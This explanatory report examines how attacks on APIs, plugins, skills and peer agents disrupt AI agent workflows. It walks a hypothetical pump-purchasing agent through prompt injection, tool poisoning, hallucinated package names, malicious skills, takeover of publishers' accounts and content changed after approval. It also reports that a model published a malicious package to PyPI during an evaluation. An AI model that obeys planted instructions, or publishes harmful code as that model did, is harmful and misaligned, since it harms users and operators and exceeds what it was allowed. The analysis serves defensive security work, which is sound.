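# How Attacks on APIs, Plugins and Peer Agents Disrupt AI Agent Workflows

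## Agents, their outside dependencies, and what counts as disruption

An AI agent is a language model that plans a task and carries it out by calling tools in a loop. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as a web search, a database query or a payment. The agent's workflow is the sequence of model calls, tool calls and messages that completes a task. The operator is the company or person who runs the agent, and many of the tools in a typical workflow belong to someone else. A dependency is anything outside the operator's control that the workflow needs in order to finish.

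Workflow disruption means stopping a workflow, stalling it, inflating its cost or corrupting its result. An attacker can do any of these without attacking the agent directly, by controlling or impairing a single service it relies on. Ordinary software has the same weakness. For example, a web shop cannot sell when its payment processor is down. Agents are more vulnerable because a language model decides during the task which services to call, then reads their replies as text that can change its next decision. *SOK* (2026), a systematisation of research on agent supply chains, describes this as a shift in the attack surface from the components that developers build into a program to the ones an agent picks up while it runs.

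### The agent loop

Michael Bolin, an engineer at OpenAI, gives an unusually concrete account of the loop in Codex, the company's coding agent. As Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes it, the program around the model does the following:

1. It assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools with their descriptions, and the user's request.
2. It sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a final message or a request for a tool call with specific arguments.
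3. If the model has asked for a tool, the program runs the call and appends the output to the prompt.
4. It queries the model again with the longer prompt, and repeats the cycle until the model produces a message for the user and no further tool call.

The loop has no fixed length. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in one turn and exhaust its context window, the maximum amount of text the model can take in and produce in a single call. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026), a study of weaknesses that arise when agents combine tools, points out that similar requests can also lead to different sequences of calls, because the model picks the tools and fills in their arguments as it goes. The study's system raised the share of target tool sequences it could get agents to follow from 27% to 95%, but it had to rewrite the prompt after each failed run.

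Outsiders can influence an agent at step 3, because a tool's output goes into the same prompt as the operator's instructions. This makes prompt injection possible, in which someone places text in material the agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 66 studies, calls prompt injection "indirect" when the agent itself retrieves the hostile text from a web page, an email, a file or a tool's response. A tool that returns an error, or nothing at all, can also disrupt the agent, because the tool's response determines what the model reads next.

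### What agents connect to, and who controls it

An API is the interface through which one program requests data or actions from another. Whoever runs the service decides what the API returns and when it changes. *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (Ferrag, Tihanyi and colleagues, 2025) reports that models gained a consistent, machine-readable way to call APIs in 2023. ChatGPT plugins and frameworks such as LangChain widened the choice of tools, but developers still had to write separate adapter code for each new service.

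The Model Context Protocol (MCP) addressed that problem with a common standard by which agents discover and call tools hosted on servers. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project released a new version on 28 July 2026 and reports close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits. Automated builds inflate this figure, so it is a poor guide to the number of agents in use. In an MCP system, the operator runs the host, the application that contains the agent. The host opens a separate connection to each server, which can be a program on the same machine or a remote service in a third party's data centre.

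The Model Context Protocol (MCP) documentation says that the full conversation stays with the host, and that a server should receive only the context it needs and should not see into other servers. Developers are responsible for following these rules. The specification states that the protocol cannot itself enforce its principles on consent, privacy and tool safety, according to TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol*. In Codex, for example, the sandbox that limits what a command can reach covers only Codex's own shell tool, and Bolin writes that tools from MCP servers are responsible for their own guardrails. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency, warns more broadly that agentic systems, especially those with MCP, bring systemic risks that established defences do not adequately address.

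A skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads to perform a kind of task. Deng et al. (2026), in *Exploiting LLM Agent Supply Chains via Payload-less Skills*, note that skills blur the separation between instructions and data, since the agent is supposed to obey what it finds in the file. The skill's author controls the wording, but an operator who keeps a local copy at least controls when that copy changes. The word "plugin" covers all such third-party add-ons, including MCP servers and skills.

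Peer agents exchange messages or work with the operator's agent and often belong to a different company. The Agent2Agent (A2A) specification gives them a common language and describes them as independent and "potentially opaque". According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, opaque means that the calling agent gets a task number, the states the task passes through and a card describing the other agent, but not that agent's tools, memory, model or plan. The caller therefore has little means of telling whether a peer is actually working when it reports that it is.

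An orchestrator is the program or agent that assigns work to tools and agents and collects the results. The operator normally runs it. Some groups of agents have no orchestrator, and the peers decide among themselves who does what. Baek and colleagues observe that security in these groups depends more on the identity and honesty of each participant.

### A purchasing agent

In a hypothetical example, a manufacturer needs 200 replacement pumps at one of its plants by Friday. A buyer passes the request to an AI purchasing agent, which relies on four outside services: a supplier's price API, a tax plugin from a small software firm, a freight company's own agent, and a payment API. The purchasing agent places the order by paying against the supplier's quote number. When nothing goes wrong, the whole process takes eight calls.

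| Call | Who answers | What it needs from earlier calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Get the price and specifications | Supplier's price API | Nothing |
| 2. Lock the price | Supplier's price API | Price (call 1) |
| 3. Find the tax category | Tax plugin | Specifications (call 1) |
| 4. Calculate the tax | Tax plugin | Locked price (call 2), category (call 3) |
| 5. Get a freight quote | Freight company's agent | Weight and size (call 1) |
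| 6. Book the freight | Freight company's agent | Freight quote (call 5) |
| 7. Authorise the payment | Payment API | Quote number (call 2), tax (call 4), freight charge (call 5) |
| 8. Collect the payment | Payment API | Authorisation number (call 7) |

The manufacturer controls the agent's prompts, the program that runs the loop and its own product database. It can choose another tax plugin, but it cannot make the current one respond or return accurate information.

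### Four ways the order can go wrong

The pump order stops if the payment API rejects every request, and the agent reports the error to the buyer. This is often the easiest outcome for the operator to notice.

The workflow stalls if the freight company's agent accepts the booking but leaves the task marked as in progress. The purchasing agent receives no error to act on, while the supplier's price lock expires and the Friday deadline approaches.

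The workflow completes at inflated cost if the tax plugin responds to each request by asking for one more detail, so that it takes twenty exchanges to do the work of one. The manufacturer still gets the right pumps at the right price, but the bill for running the model has multiplied. The agent's loop makes this worse because each new query to the model includes all the earlier results. Bolin acknowledges that the amount of data Codex sends grows with the square of the conversation's length, although caching keeps the larger expense, running the model, closer to proportional. "Cost" here means the cost of doing the task, so a doctored price API that makes the manufacturer overpay for the pumps counts as a corrupted result instead.

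The order goes through incorrectly if the plugin returns another country's tax rate, the freight agent books delivery to the wrong plant, or the payment API takes the money but reports a failure, so the agent pays again. Some of these failures go undetected because the data look normal, and the agent carries on.

The outcomes overlap. A stall becomes a stop once the operator's time limit expires, and an agent that keeps checking for updates during a stall also increases its running cost. The buyer's final result helps distinguish these outcomes: no order, an order still open, a correct order with an excessive running cost, or a wrong order.

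Disruption is distinct from data theft, though attackers often use the same routes for both. Security engineers separate confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (data and actions stay correct) and availability (the system keeps working). Theft breaks confidentiality, a wrong order is a failure of integrity, and stops, stalls and inflated costs are failures of availability. The same point of entry can lead to different harms, as Baek and colleagues show by comparing two experiments on traffic between agents. In one, an attacker intercepts messages and changes the answers that a chain of agents gives to multiple-choice questions. In the other, one agent extracts fictitious personal data that only another agent held.

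A planted post that leads a shopping agent to a thief's site could also disrupt its work by leading it to a page where it can't finish its task. *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a theft experiment from early 2025 that used a website for a fictitious refrigerator and planted Reddit posts that led to it. Anthropic's Computer Use agent, which operates a web browser, gave away details such as card numbers and addresses in all 10 trials in which it arrived from a planted post. When the researchers gave it the link to the same site directly, the attack failed in all 10. Ten trials is a small number and the agent is long out of date, so the rates are weak evidence about current products. The contrast still suggests that the route mattered, since the only thing that changed was whether the agent came through a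 site it trusted.

### The attacker

Li and colleagues distinguish malicious users, who talk to the agent directly, from external attackers, who manipulate the web content, data sources or API responses the agent depends on. Disruption through dependencies comes from external attackers. They control or impair a dependency, perhaps by taking over an existing service or publishing a malicious one, but they do not control the model or the operator's prompts and servers.

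Controlling a service gives an attacker different powers from impairing it. Someone who controls the tax plugin can read the requests that reach it, refuse or delay them, return false figures, reword the plugin's description, and add text meant as a prompt injection. Someone who floods the freight company's servers with traffic can make its agent slow or unreachable, but cannot control what the agent replies. Neither attacker can answer on behalf of the payment API. If the host keeps its connections separate, the person controlling the tax plugin may never see the payment details. But the plugin's output still goes into the prompt that the model uses to decide how much to pay.

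This is a stronger attacker than some researchers assume. Wu and colleagues, for example, assume an attacker who cannot alter any tool's code and works only through hostile content and user requests. The stronger assumption seems to us the right default for dependencies, because the operator did not write the tax plugin and may be unable to inspect the copy that runs on its vendor's machines. We leave out malicious users, dishonest employees of the operator, and models with hidden flaws from training, which are real problems with different remedies.

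### How one failure reaches the rest of the order

Wu and colleagues describe two ways in which tools depend on each other. In a direct dependency, a later tool takes part of an earlier tool's output as its input, as when a search returns a web address and a download tool fetches it. The table above contains many of these. The current version of MCP makes some of them easy to see, because the protocol no longer keeps a session that ties one call to the next. In a shopping example from the Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement of that change, a tool creates a basket and returns an identifier, which the model passes back when it adds an item. The quote number in the pump order works the same way. If the price API doesn't return it, the agent cannot authorise the payment (call 7) and so has nothing to collect (call 8), even if the payment API is working.

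A dependency can be indirect, as when one tool's output is stored in a file, database, search index or cache and another tool reads it later. Suppose the purchasing agent gets the pumps' tax category from the outside plugin and saves it in the manufacturer's own product database to avoid another call next time. If the category is false, next month's order will be wrong too, even if the operator has disconnected the plugin in the meantime.

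Chains like these are common. Wu and colleagues examined 20 popular open-source agent applications with 998 tools between them and found 2,388 candidate chains that could carry data into a high-risk operation, such as running a command. They confirmed 365 vulnerabilities, 302 of which needed more than one tool. They were looking for dangerous actions, not stalled orders, and tuned their prompts to force each chain, so the figures don't measure how often disruption occurs in ordinary use. The figures do suggest that testing tools one at a time misses most of these vulnerabilities. In a post on tool descriptions, the MCP project similarly treats the risk of data theft as a property of the whole session rather than of any single server, because users routinely combine tools from several servers (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

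Even without an attacker, a chain is less reliable than its links. If a workflow needs n calls, all of them must succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, then the workflow succeeds with probability

p × p × … × p = p^n.

For the pump order, n is 8. If each call succeeds 99% of the time, the order succeeds with probability 0.99^8, or about 92.3%, so roughly one order in thirteen fails. A task of 100 calls at the same reliability would finish only about 37% of the time. For the eight-call order to succeed 99% of the time, each call would have to succeed about 99.87% of the time.

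Assuming that calls fail independently overstates the order's chance of success in some respects and understates it in others. One reason it can understate the chance is that the eight calls go to only four parties, and a tax plugin that is down for call 3 is probably still down for call 4. If calls to the same party always succeeded or failed together, the order would depend on four events instead of eight, and its chance of success would rise to 0.99^4, about 96.1%.

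In an attack, by contrast, the attacker chooses which probability to change. If each call has its own probability of success, the order succeeds with probability p1 × p2 × … × p8. Disabling the tax plugin sets p3 and p4 to zero, so the product is zero even if every other service is perfect. One independent retry raises a call's chance of success from 99% to 99.99%, but any number of retries against a disabled service leaves that chance at zero. Only a substitute for the plugin would allow the order to succeed.

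Past reliability is also a weak guide to what an attacker will do. A plugin could answer correctly for months, reject one urgent order, and still have an excellent average. The formula counts only whether a call succeeds, which in practice usually means that it returned an acceptable-looking reply. If a plugin always returned a plausible but false tax rate, the calculated figure would stay at 92.3%, and the manufacturer would pay the wrong tax on nearly every order.

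## How attackers get control of a dependency

A supply-chain attack reaches its victim through a component or supplier the victim trusts. An attacker who wants to interfere with the pump order may find that the manufacturer's own systems are well defended, but that the small firm that makes the tax plugin has much weaker defences. The manufacturer gave that firm a role in the workflow when it connected the plugin, and an attacker can take over that role by imitating the firm, breaking into its accounts or tampering with its software.

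Ordinary software has had this problem for decades. Developers build programs largely from packages, bundles of reusable code that other people publish in public registries such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python). A harmful package can reach every program that includes it.

### How agents change the supply chain

*SOK* contrasts the "static" supply chain of ordinary software with the "dynamic" one of agents. Developers of ordinary software declare which libraries a program needs, and they can check signatures and scan the code before release. An agent gathers documents, APIs and tools during the task, so nobody can list them all beforehand. The paper's example is an AI travel agent that searches the web for hotels near a conference in Berlin, reads a blog post about a corporate discount, then downloads and runs a Python library the post recommends. The operator approved neither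 the post nor the library. The chain can also form a loop, because one agent may later read what another has written to a shared site.

*SOK* calls this attacker a "man in the environment". The attacker plants material where an agent is likely to look and waits for the agent to fetch it, rather than tampering with the network connection.

The contrast holds well for web pages and for services that run on other companies' machines. It is weaker for plugins, since many of them are ordinary packages. Developers distribute MCP servers through npm and PyPI, and a malicious one can run code during installation like any other package. Ordinary software is also less static than the contrast implies. A developer who requests the latest version of a library gets whatever its publisher released last, and a web shop depends on its payment processor at the moment of sale. Some agents also don't choose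 their own suppliers. In the pump order, the manufacturer picked all four services. It is probably more useful to ask whether a person or a model chooses the component, and whether the component can change after someone has checked it.

In July 2026, one attacker used both a package registry and a directory of skills, which allows a rough comparison of how quickly malicious uploads are caught on each. The first-hand account is *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, from Zenity Labs, the research group of a company that sells security for agents. The attacker published a credential-stealing package on PyPI on 13 July, and outside researchers spotted it in under two hours. They caught a second package a week later within an hour. The attacker's skills on skills.sh, a directory that the cloud company Vercel runs, had been malicious since 11 July and were still on the trending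 list when Zenity found them on 1 August.

One likely reason is that the packages contained the stealing program itself, while the skills contained only written instructions for fetching it. One campaign isn't enough to show that PyPI is generally safer, and both packages were still being downloaded until 26 July, well after researchers had identified them.

Package registries have also had much longer to improve. According to SecureWorld's *We Spent 15 Years Securing the Supply Chain*, npm made two-factor login mandatory for its top packages only in 2022, and did not revoke its oldest type of publishing token until December 2025, 15 years after npm launched. Plugins on npm benefit from npm's controls, so the article goes too far in claiming that the agent ecosystem has none of them, although a skill copied from a repository may lack them.

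### The routes in

*SOK* divides an agent's use of a tool into three phases: choosing the tool, loading its code, and invoking it. Its list of attacks omits account takeover and changes after approval, but both fit the loading phase because the agent has chosen the right tool and receives the wrong content. The table shows how the main routes of attack apply to the purchasing agent's tax plugin.

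| Phase | Route | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing | Register an invented name | Publishes a plugin under a plausible name that the model made up |
| Choosing | Win selection | Describes a rival plugin so that it matches the agent's request better than the honest one |
| Loading | Take over the publisher | Releases an "update" from the tax firm's own account |
| Loading | Compromise a component's components | Tampers with a rounding library that the plugin includes |
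| Loading | Change content after approval | Rewrites the plugin's setup page a month after the manufacturer reviewed it |
| Invoking | Misuse permissions or arguments | Uses the plugin's access to product files to read payment credentials as well |

### Choosing a tool

Language models sometimes produce names of packages that do not exist. *SOK* cites evidence that the same invented names recur across models and prompts, so an attacker can predict a likely name and register it. An agent that requests the package then runs the attacker's code instead of getting an error.

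Charlie Eriksen, in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, describes registering an unclaimed package name before an attacker did. A model had invented the name while writing a batch of 47 skills, by merging the names of two real JavaScript packages. Someone added the skills to a popular GitHub repository in October 2025, apparently without review, and other people copied them. By the time Eriksen registered the name in January 2026, 237 repositories contained instructions to install the package.

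Eriksen's package was empty, so no harmful payload ran. After an initial burst, which he attributes to registry mirrors and security scanners, it was downloaded one to four times a day. Eriksen thinks these downloads came from agents following the skills. That is plausible, but a download counter can't distinguish an agent from a person or a script. The finding that copying made one model's mistake permanent is better supported, and it means an attacker would not have needed another model to repeat the mistake.

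Zenity also found "hundreds" of reserved but empty package names, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*. The article says attackers are keeping them for later use, though an empty package is weak evidence of its owner's intent.

Attackers also imitate names that do exist. ClawHub is the official marketplace of skills for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. In February 2026 someone published a skill there named "clawhub" that posed as the marketplace's own command-line tool. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* reports that a variant with nearly 100 installations remained active after the original was gone.

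Attackers could also take over old server addresses. Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* reports that the security company Ox Security examined 5,095 hostnames belonging to MCP servers and found that over 2% (at least 100) no longer led anywhere. Some were available to buy, so a new owner could answer requests from any agent still set up to use the old server. The article does not describe anyone carrying out this attack.

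An attacker can also publish a tool under its own honest-looking name and try to get agents to choose it. Agents often choose a tool by comparing its description with the request, and *SOK* warns that a description tuned to common requests can push legitimate tools down the ranking. Its evidence comes from benchmarks, in which small changes to descriptions led strong models to choose worse tools. In a related tactic, the skills.sh attacker used files that described their copy of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, as the only supported version and warned agents against installing the genuine package.

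People choose many of an agent's dependencies, and they rely on popularity to do so. Orca Security, a security company, tested a marketplace for coding-agent skills and found that anyone could inflate a skill's install count without logging in. FAUN.dev's *Skill Issues*, a summary of the tests, adds that a new skill could override an installed one of the same name without alerting the user.

### The ClawHub skills

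The malicious ClawHub skills of early 2026 depended heavily on persuading users to run malware themselves. Many posed as tools for automated cryptocurrency trading. Their documentation led users to download software or run commands that installed password-stealing malware, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026). The agent's marketplace served mainly to bring users to the malware.

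Estimates of the number of malicious skills vary. ThaiCERT reports more than 230 across ClawHub and GitHub. The security company Koi first counted 341 among 2,857 skills on ClawHub, about 12%. It later raised the count to 824, but the marketplace had grown to over 10,700 skills by then, so the malicious share had fallen below 8%. Bitdefender analysed skills in the platform's first weeks and estimated that about 17% were malicious, according to Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks. These estimates cover different collections on different dates, so they can't be combined.

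All of these figures count skills, so they don't show how many victims there were or how many computers ran the malware. According to OpenSourceMalware, which found 386 malicious skills in the larger of two waves, the malware steals exchange keys, cryptocurrency wallet keys, server login credentials, and browser passwords once a user runs it.

### Loading the tool's code

Attackers want publishers' accounts because updates from them look legitimate. On 17 November 2026 someone published two malicious versions of agent-framework, Microsoft's official toolkit for building agents. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026) reports the findings of three security companies that caught the two versions. The attacker uploaded the second version after PyPI quarantined the first, so the quarantine had not ended their access to the account.

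The payload used a file that Python processes whenever it starts, so it could run even if someone installed the package and never used it. Both versions still relied on Microsoft's genuine core package, and the framework worked normally while the payload collected credentials. The payload also requested new access tokens from cloud services, although StepSecurity, one of the three companies, could not confirm that any service issued one. The package has about 192,500 downloads a month across all its versions, which is a poor guide to how many people installed these two.

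An attacker may be able to alter a dependency without the publisher's password. In July 2025, someone altered the code editor extension for Amazon Q, Amazon's AI coding assistant, through a malicious pull request, which is a proposed change to a project's code. According to Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution*, the change contained instructions to wipe the user's files and their resources on Amazon's cloud. Amazon released the altered version to users, but said in its security bulletin that a syntax error had stopped the planted code from running and that no customer's systems had changed.

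### Components inside components

Most plugins include packages by other developers, which include further packages. An attacker who controls any of them can change what the plugin does. *SOK* points out that common package managers allow code to run during installation, and that agents tend to treat installing a package as a routine part of the task. The harmful code may therefore run before the agent first calls the plugin.

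The Microsoft case has this form for anyone downstream. A software firm that built a freight-booking agent with the affected version would have exposed its build machines to the payload, even if its own code was sound.

A hidden component can be missing from every dependency list. Digitpatrox describes 126 npm packages, downloaded 86,000 times in total, that appeared to security scanners to have no dependencies. Each package fetched its malicious code from elsewhere during installation, and the attacker could send different code to different people. Because the attacker controlled both the packages and the code they fetched, the case shows how to hide a component but is less useful for judging how often attackers compromise a legitimate plugin through one.

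### Changing content after approval

A review covers a component as it was on one day. The security company AIR tested what happens afterwards with a fake skill, which it described in June 2026. The skill offered to build a web page with Stitch, a design tool from Google. The Hacker News (2026) gives the sequence:

1. AIR wrote a skill with no harmful code. For setup instructions, the skill directed the agent to a documentation page at an address that resembled Google's but belonged to AIR. At first this address led to the genuine documentation.
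2. AIR submitted the skill to a GitHub collection with about 36,000 stars, the site's marks of approval. The collection accepted it after a few days, and the skill shared in its reputation.
3. Every scanner that AIR tried passed the skill. The company then advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.
4. After people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the documentation with instructions to download and run a script.

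The skill's own files did not change between the scan and the attack. AIR says the payload ran and was harmless by design, only sending the user's email address to the company. Based on a count of these responses, AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents, some on corporate accounts. Nobody has independently confirmed the figure, and AIR was about to launch a marketplace for vetted skills.

The evidence for the method is better. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, traced the submission, its review and the skill file on GitHub, where the file was still available in September. He argues that every instruction in it would be reasonable in an honest skill for a new product. The instructions were to consult the current documentation, install what was missing, and avoid bothering the user with technical details. Only the address was wrong, and a reviewer would have had to know where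 Google hosts Stitch to notice. A scanner that examined only the submitted files had little chance of catching it. Eriksen traced the invented package name to the same collection that accepted this skill, which suggests that the collection's stars reflected popularity more than careful review.

The attacker on skills.sh used the same delay with harmful intent. On 2 July they registered a web address and a GitHub organisation with names similar to Paperclip's, and copied its source code. Zenity Labs found that the skills were still exact copies of the originals on 5 July, when one already showed 2,264 installs. On 11 July the attacker added a malicious setup guide in seven places. The main skill files still described legitimate tasks, and an agent would open the guide only if it needed to install or start Paperclip. Several skills also referred the agent to one another, so a harmless-looking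 one could lead to the guide.

Zenity ran the skills in a test environment and observed the payload arrive and collect credentials, but the number of victims is unknown. By 2 August, the counters for several related skills showed a combined total of more than 1.7 million installs, but Vercel counts installs, not people. Vercel and GitHub removed the skills within 12 hours of Zenity's report, though copies may survive elsewhere.

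Orca found in tests that ordinary updates can have the same effect. The marketplace scanned skills when they were created and again when they reached certain levels of popularity. Users could update many skills at once without reviewing each one. AppSec Adventures' *Skill Issues* (2026) reports that all three of Orca's attacks passed the audits and ran code on users' machines.

Noma Security considers skills less exposed to later changes than MCP servers, Help Net Security reports. A skill is usually a fixed file that someone must update by hand, whereas an operator can set up an MCP server to fetch the newest version every time the agent loads. A fixed file offers no protection if it sends the agent to a web page that someone else can edit, or if the user accepts updates in bulk. Pinning, which fixes a dependency to one exact version, has the same limits.

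### Invoking the tool

An attack can also succeed when the agent has chosen a genuine tool and loaded the right code. *SOK* describes two weaknesses that allow this. The first is excessive permission. An agent holds broad, long-lasting access in case a task needs it, and an attacker persuades the agent to use that access for something else. The second is in the arguments, the details an agent fills in when it calls a tool. For example, hostile text in a supplier's reply could lead the purchasing agent to book freight to the wrong plant through the legitimate freight company.

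Ox Security demonstrated the permissions problem in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using an older model, Haiku 3.5. A malicious MCP server requested access to a harmless file, and the user chose to always allow such requests. The server then requested a file that commonly holds passwords and received it without another permission prompt. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic replied that the setting works as documented and that the model's ability to notice malicious content is not a security boundary. That is a fair description of the setting, but a user who has just approved one harmless file may not realise how much they have allowed.

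Some malicious tools do nothing harmful until the agent uses them. Xygeni's *SkillLeak, Browser Credential Theft via MCP Skill* describes an npm package whose installation script behaved exactly as documented. The code for stealing browser credentials was in separate scripts for the agent to call later, so a scanner that checked only the installation step would have found nothing wrong. Digitpatrox reports that an MCP server for sending email added the attacker as a hidden recipient of every message. The payload was part of the tool's normal operation, so the messages still went out and the agent had no error to report.

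### How common each route is

These cases came to light because someone found them interesting enough to investigate, so they are a poor guide to which routes attackers use most. Ox Security's *Plug and Pray* report has a much larger sample. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the company analysed 542,207 open-source components from npm, PyPI, MCP servers and agent skills between July and October 2026.

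The best-defined percentages describe only components that Ox had already flagged as suspicious. Among flagged MCP servers, 22% contained prompt injection or "tool poisoning" (hostile instructions in a tool's description), and 16% contained code that runs when someone installs or loads the component. For flagged skills, the figures were 26% and 0%. Instructions to send data out appeared in 44% of skills. The article doesn't say explicitly whether that means flagged skills, though the context suggests it.

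Ox found hostile instructions in 22% of the MCP servers it flagged, not in 22% of all MCP servers. The article does not give the number of flagged servers, so the number with hostile instructions can't be calculated. The zero for skills is less surprising than it looks, because a skill is mainly text and often has no installation step in which code could run.

Ox also reports that it could identify a source owner for 70% of MCP servers, compared with 93% of npm packages. It says 67% of the servers ran on infrastructure their publishers controlled. An outsider can't verify what code such a server runs. Ox says 82% "were malicious in their first observed version". The article is unclear about the denominator for these figures, but the 82% only makes sense as a share of components that Ox judged malicious.

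On that reading, at most 18% turned malicious after Ox first saw them. This suggests that most attackers, unlike those in the AIR and skills.sh cases, don't build trust with a clean version first. But the survey may undercount delayed attacks, because a component that changes later or relies on an outside page is harder to flag. Ox also sells security products, so it benefits if the problem looks large.

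### What the attackers wanted

Most of these attackers wanted credentials, and they can collect more if the compromised tool keeps working. The malicious agent-framework releases left the framework running. Another campaign, TrojanPony, offered "enhanced" copies of popular skills for Claude Code. IT之家's *速查：专盯 AI Skills 的新型攻击肆虐网络，超 480 个开源仓库沦陷*, a Chinese news report from December 2026, relays AIR's finding that these copies also kept the originals' functions, which made users less likely to notice the bundled password stealer. AIR linked 487 repositories to the campaign. Of these, 413 were copies of malicious skills, and most of the rest involved a fake version of a video game or belonged to legitimate developers whose repositories the attackers had compromised.

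The attacker can also be an agent. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that one of its models had published a malicious package to PyPI during a cybersecurity evaluation, and that the package ran on 15 systems.

Of these cases, only the Amazon Q attack planted instructions that would have destroyed files and cloud resources, stopping a developer's work at once. Amazon says the instructions never ran, so the payload itself caused no disruption. The other payloads stole information, which in AIR's test was an email address, and the accounts of them include no report of a stopped workflow.

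This is some evidence that attackers have so far found theft more rewarding than disruption, but not that disruption is difficult. Anyone able to publish a credential stealer under Microsoft's name could also have published a version that failed to start or quietly altered an agent's results. Reports of malicious packages also probably miss some disruption, because an operator may blame a failed order on an ordinary fault.

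### When the response stops the work

Even an attack that leaves a tool working can interrupt the workflow once someone discovers it. After the agent-framework attack, StepSecurity advised anyone who had installed either release to isolate the affected machines before running Python again and to rebuild them from a clean base. An agent on such a machine has to stop until the rebuild is finished. Help Net Security reports that OX recommended treating every secret the machine could reach as compromised. Replacing a password or key can break a connection until the operator has updated every program that uses it.

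The Salesloft Drift compromise of August 2025 shows this effect across many companies. Drift was an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Many connected it to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records. These connections used OAuth tokens, digital keys that let one service act in another without a password. According to Google's threat intelligence team, an attacker stole the tokens from Drift and used them to export data from customers' Salesforce accounts between 8 and 18 August. The team concluded that the attacker was mainly after credentials. Google estimated that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected.

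The attacker had no need to interrupt Drift, and the service kept working during the theft. The interruption came afterwards:

- **20 August:** Salesloft, which owned Drift, worked with Salesforce to revoke all of Drift's active tokens. This disconnected every customer's Drift from Salesforce, whether or not the attacker had used that customer's token.
- **28 August:** Salesforce disabled its connections to Salesloft's other products as well.
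- **5 September:** Salesloft took Drift itself offline, so the chat agent disappeared from customers' websites.
- **7 September:** Salesforce restored the connections to Salesloft's other products, but not to Drift.

A company that used Salesloft's sales software but had never installed Drift therefore lost its Salesforce connection for about ten days. The dates show how long the outage lasted, but not how much work it disrupted. A sales team could still have entered some records by hand, while an automated workflow that needed the connection would have failed or waited.

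Revoking the tokens was still the right decision, since the attacker could otherwise have continued to export data. But the companies could not quickly tell which connections were safe, so they also cut off customers who may not have been compromised, which caused part of the disruption. An attacker could cause this kind of outage deliberately by staging a theft that is easy to discover, so that the supplier shuts off its own service in response.

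The theft of another customer's data from the freight company could interrupt the purchasing agent in the same way. If the company revoked every customer's access, the agent could not get a quote (call 5) or book the delivery (call 6), even though nobody had tampered with the pump order. It would have to wait until someone at the manufacturer approved a new connection, and the price lock could expire before then.

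## When a tool fails or returns false data

A loud failure returns an error the agent can read, while a quiet failure returns wrong or incomplete data that looks normal. When the freight company revokes access, the purchasing agent receives an error that it can pass on to the buyer. If an attacker instead changed the quote from $900 to $1,400, nothing in the reply would show that the price was wrong.

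Most of the evidence on how agents handle such failures comes from fault injection tests, which deliberately cause failures to see how a system responds. An attacker who controls a dependency can cause any of the faults in the table, while a flood of traffic mostly causes timeouts and refused requests.

| Fault | What the purchasing agent sees | Loud or quiet | What agents tend to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
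| Timeout | No reply from the tax plugin, then an error when the time limit expires | Loud, but only after the wait | Notice it, and often try the same tool again |
| Refusal of service | A message that access is denied | Loud | Report that the data are unavailable |
| Rate limiting | A message that it has sent too many requests | Loud | Often fail to repeat the call, even when a repeat would work |
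| Missing tool | The tax plugin is no longer available | Loud | Look for another route, often without success |
| Changed data format | The price API rejects a field name it used to accept | Usually loud | Rebuild the call, at the cost of extra steps |
| Partial response | A price list with half its rows missing | Quiet | Calculate from the rows that arrived |
| Stale value | Last year's price | Quiet | Present it as current about half the time |
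| Plausible false value | $480 instead of $400 | Quiet | Use it, often without comment |

### Loud failures

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured separately whether agents notice a fault and whether they finish the task. Three ordinary models and a "reasoning" version of each, which works through a problem before it answers, attempted 24 multi-step tasks in simulated environments, including travel booking, share trading and a file system. A layer between the agents and their tools injected at most one fault per trial, either a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter or a false value. Kraishan analysed 1,694 of the 1,920 trials. In the others the fault never took effect, mostly because the agent didn't call the affected tool.

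The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with a loud failure, and the rate was almost identical for timeouts, missing tools and renamed parameters. They were worse at finishing the task. Kraishan counted an agent as recovered if it left the environment in the same state as a run without a fault. Because a model's choices vary, two fault-free runs matched only 63.3% of the time, so that is the fair baseline. A missing tool cut the rate to 39.9%. Timeouts and renamed parameters left it at 59% to 60%, which is within ordinary variation, though a renamed parameter added an average of 1.85 steps.

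Agents often seem to mistake a temporary fault for an error of their own. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, class rate limits and dropped connections as transient errors, for which the right response is to repeat the same call if that is safe. Five of the six fairly small open models they compared did this in at most 37% of cases, and one never did. In Kraishan's trials with a timeout, agents called the same tool at least three times in a row 21.4% of the time, but they mostly changed the arguments, and made three or more identical calls in a row only 1.1% of the time. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, found the same pattern in one agent, whose written reasoning would suggest that it had used the wrong parameters before it varied the call or tried a similar tool.

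Retrying with different details does little harm in a price lookup but could be expensive in a payment, because the second request may look like a new payment. Woo and colleagues also warn that a timeout does not prove that the original request failed. An attacker could exploit this by letting a payment go through and withholding the confirmation.

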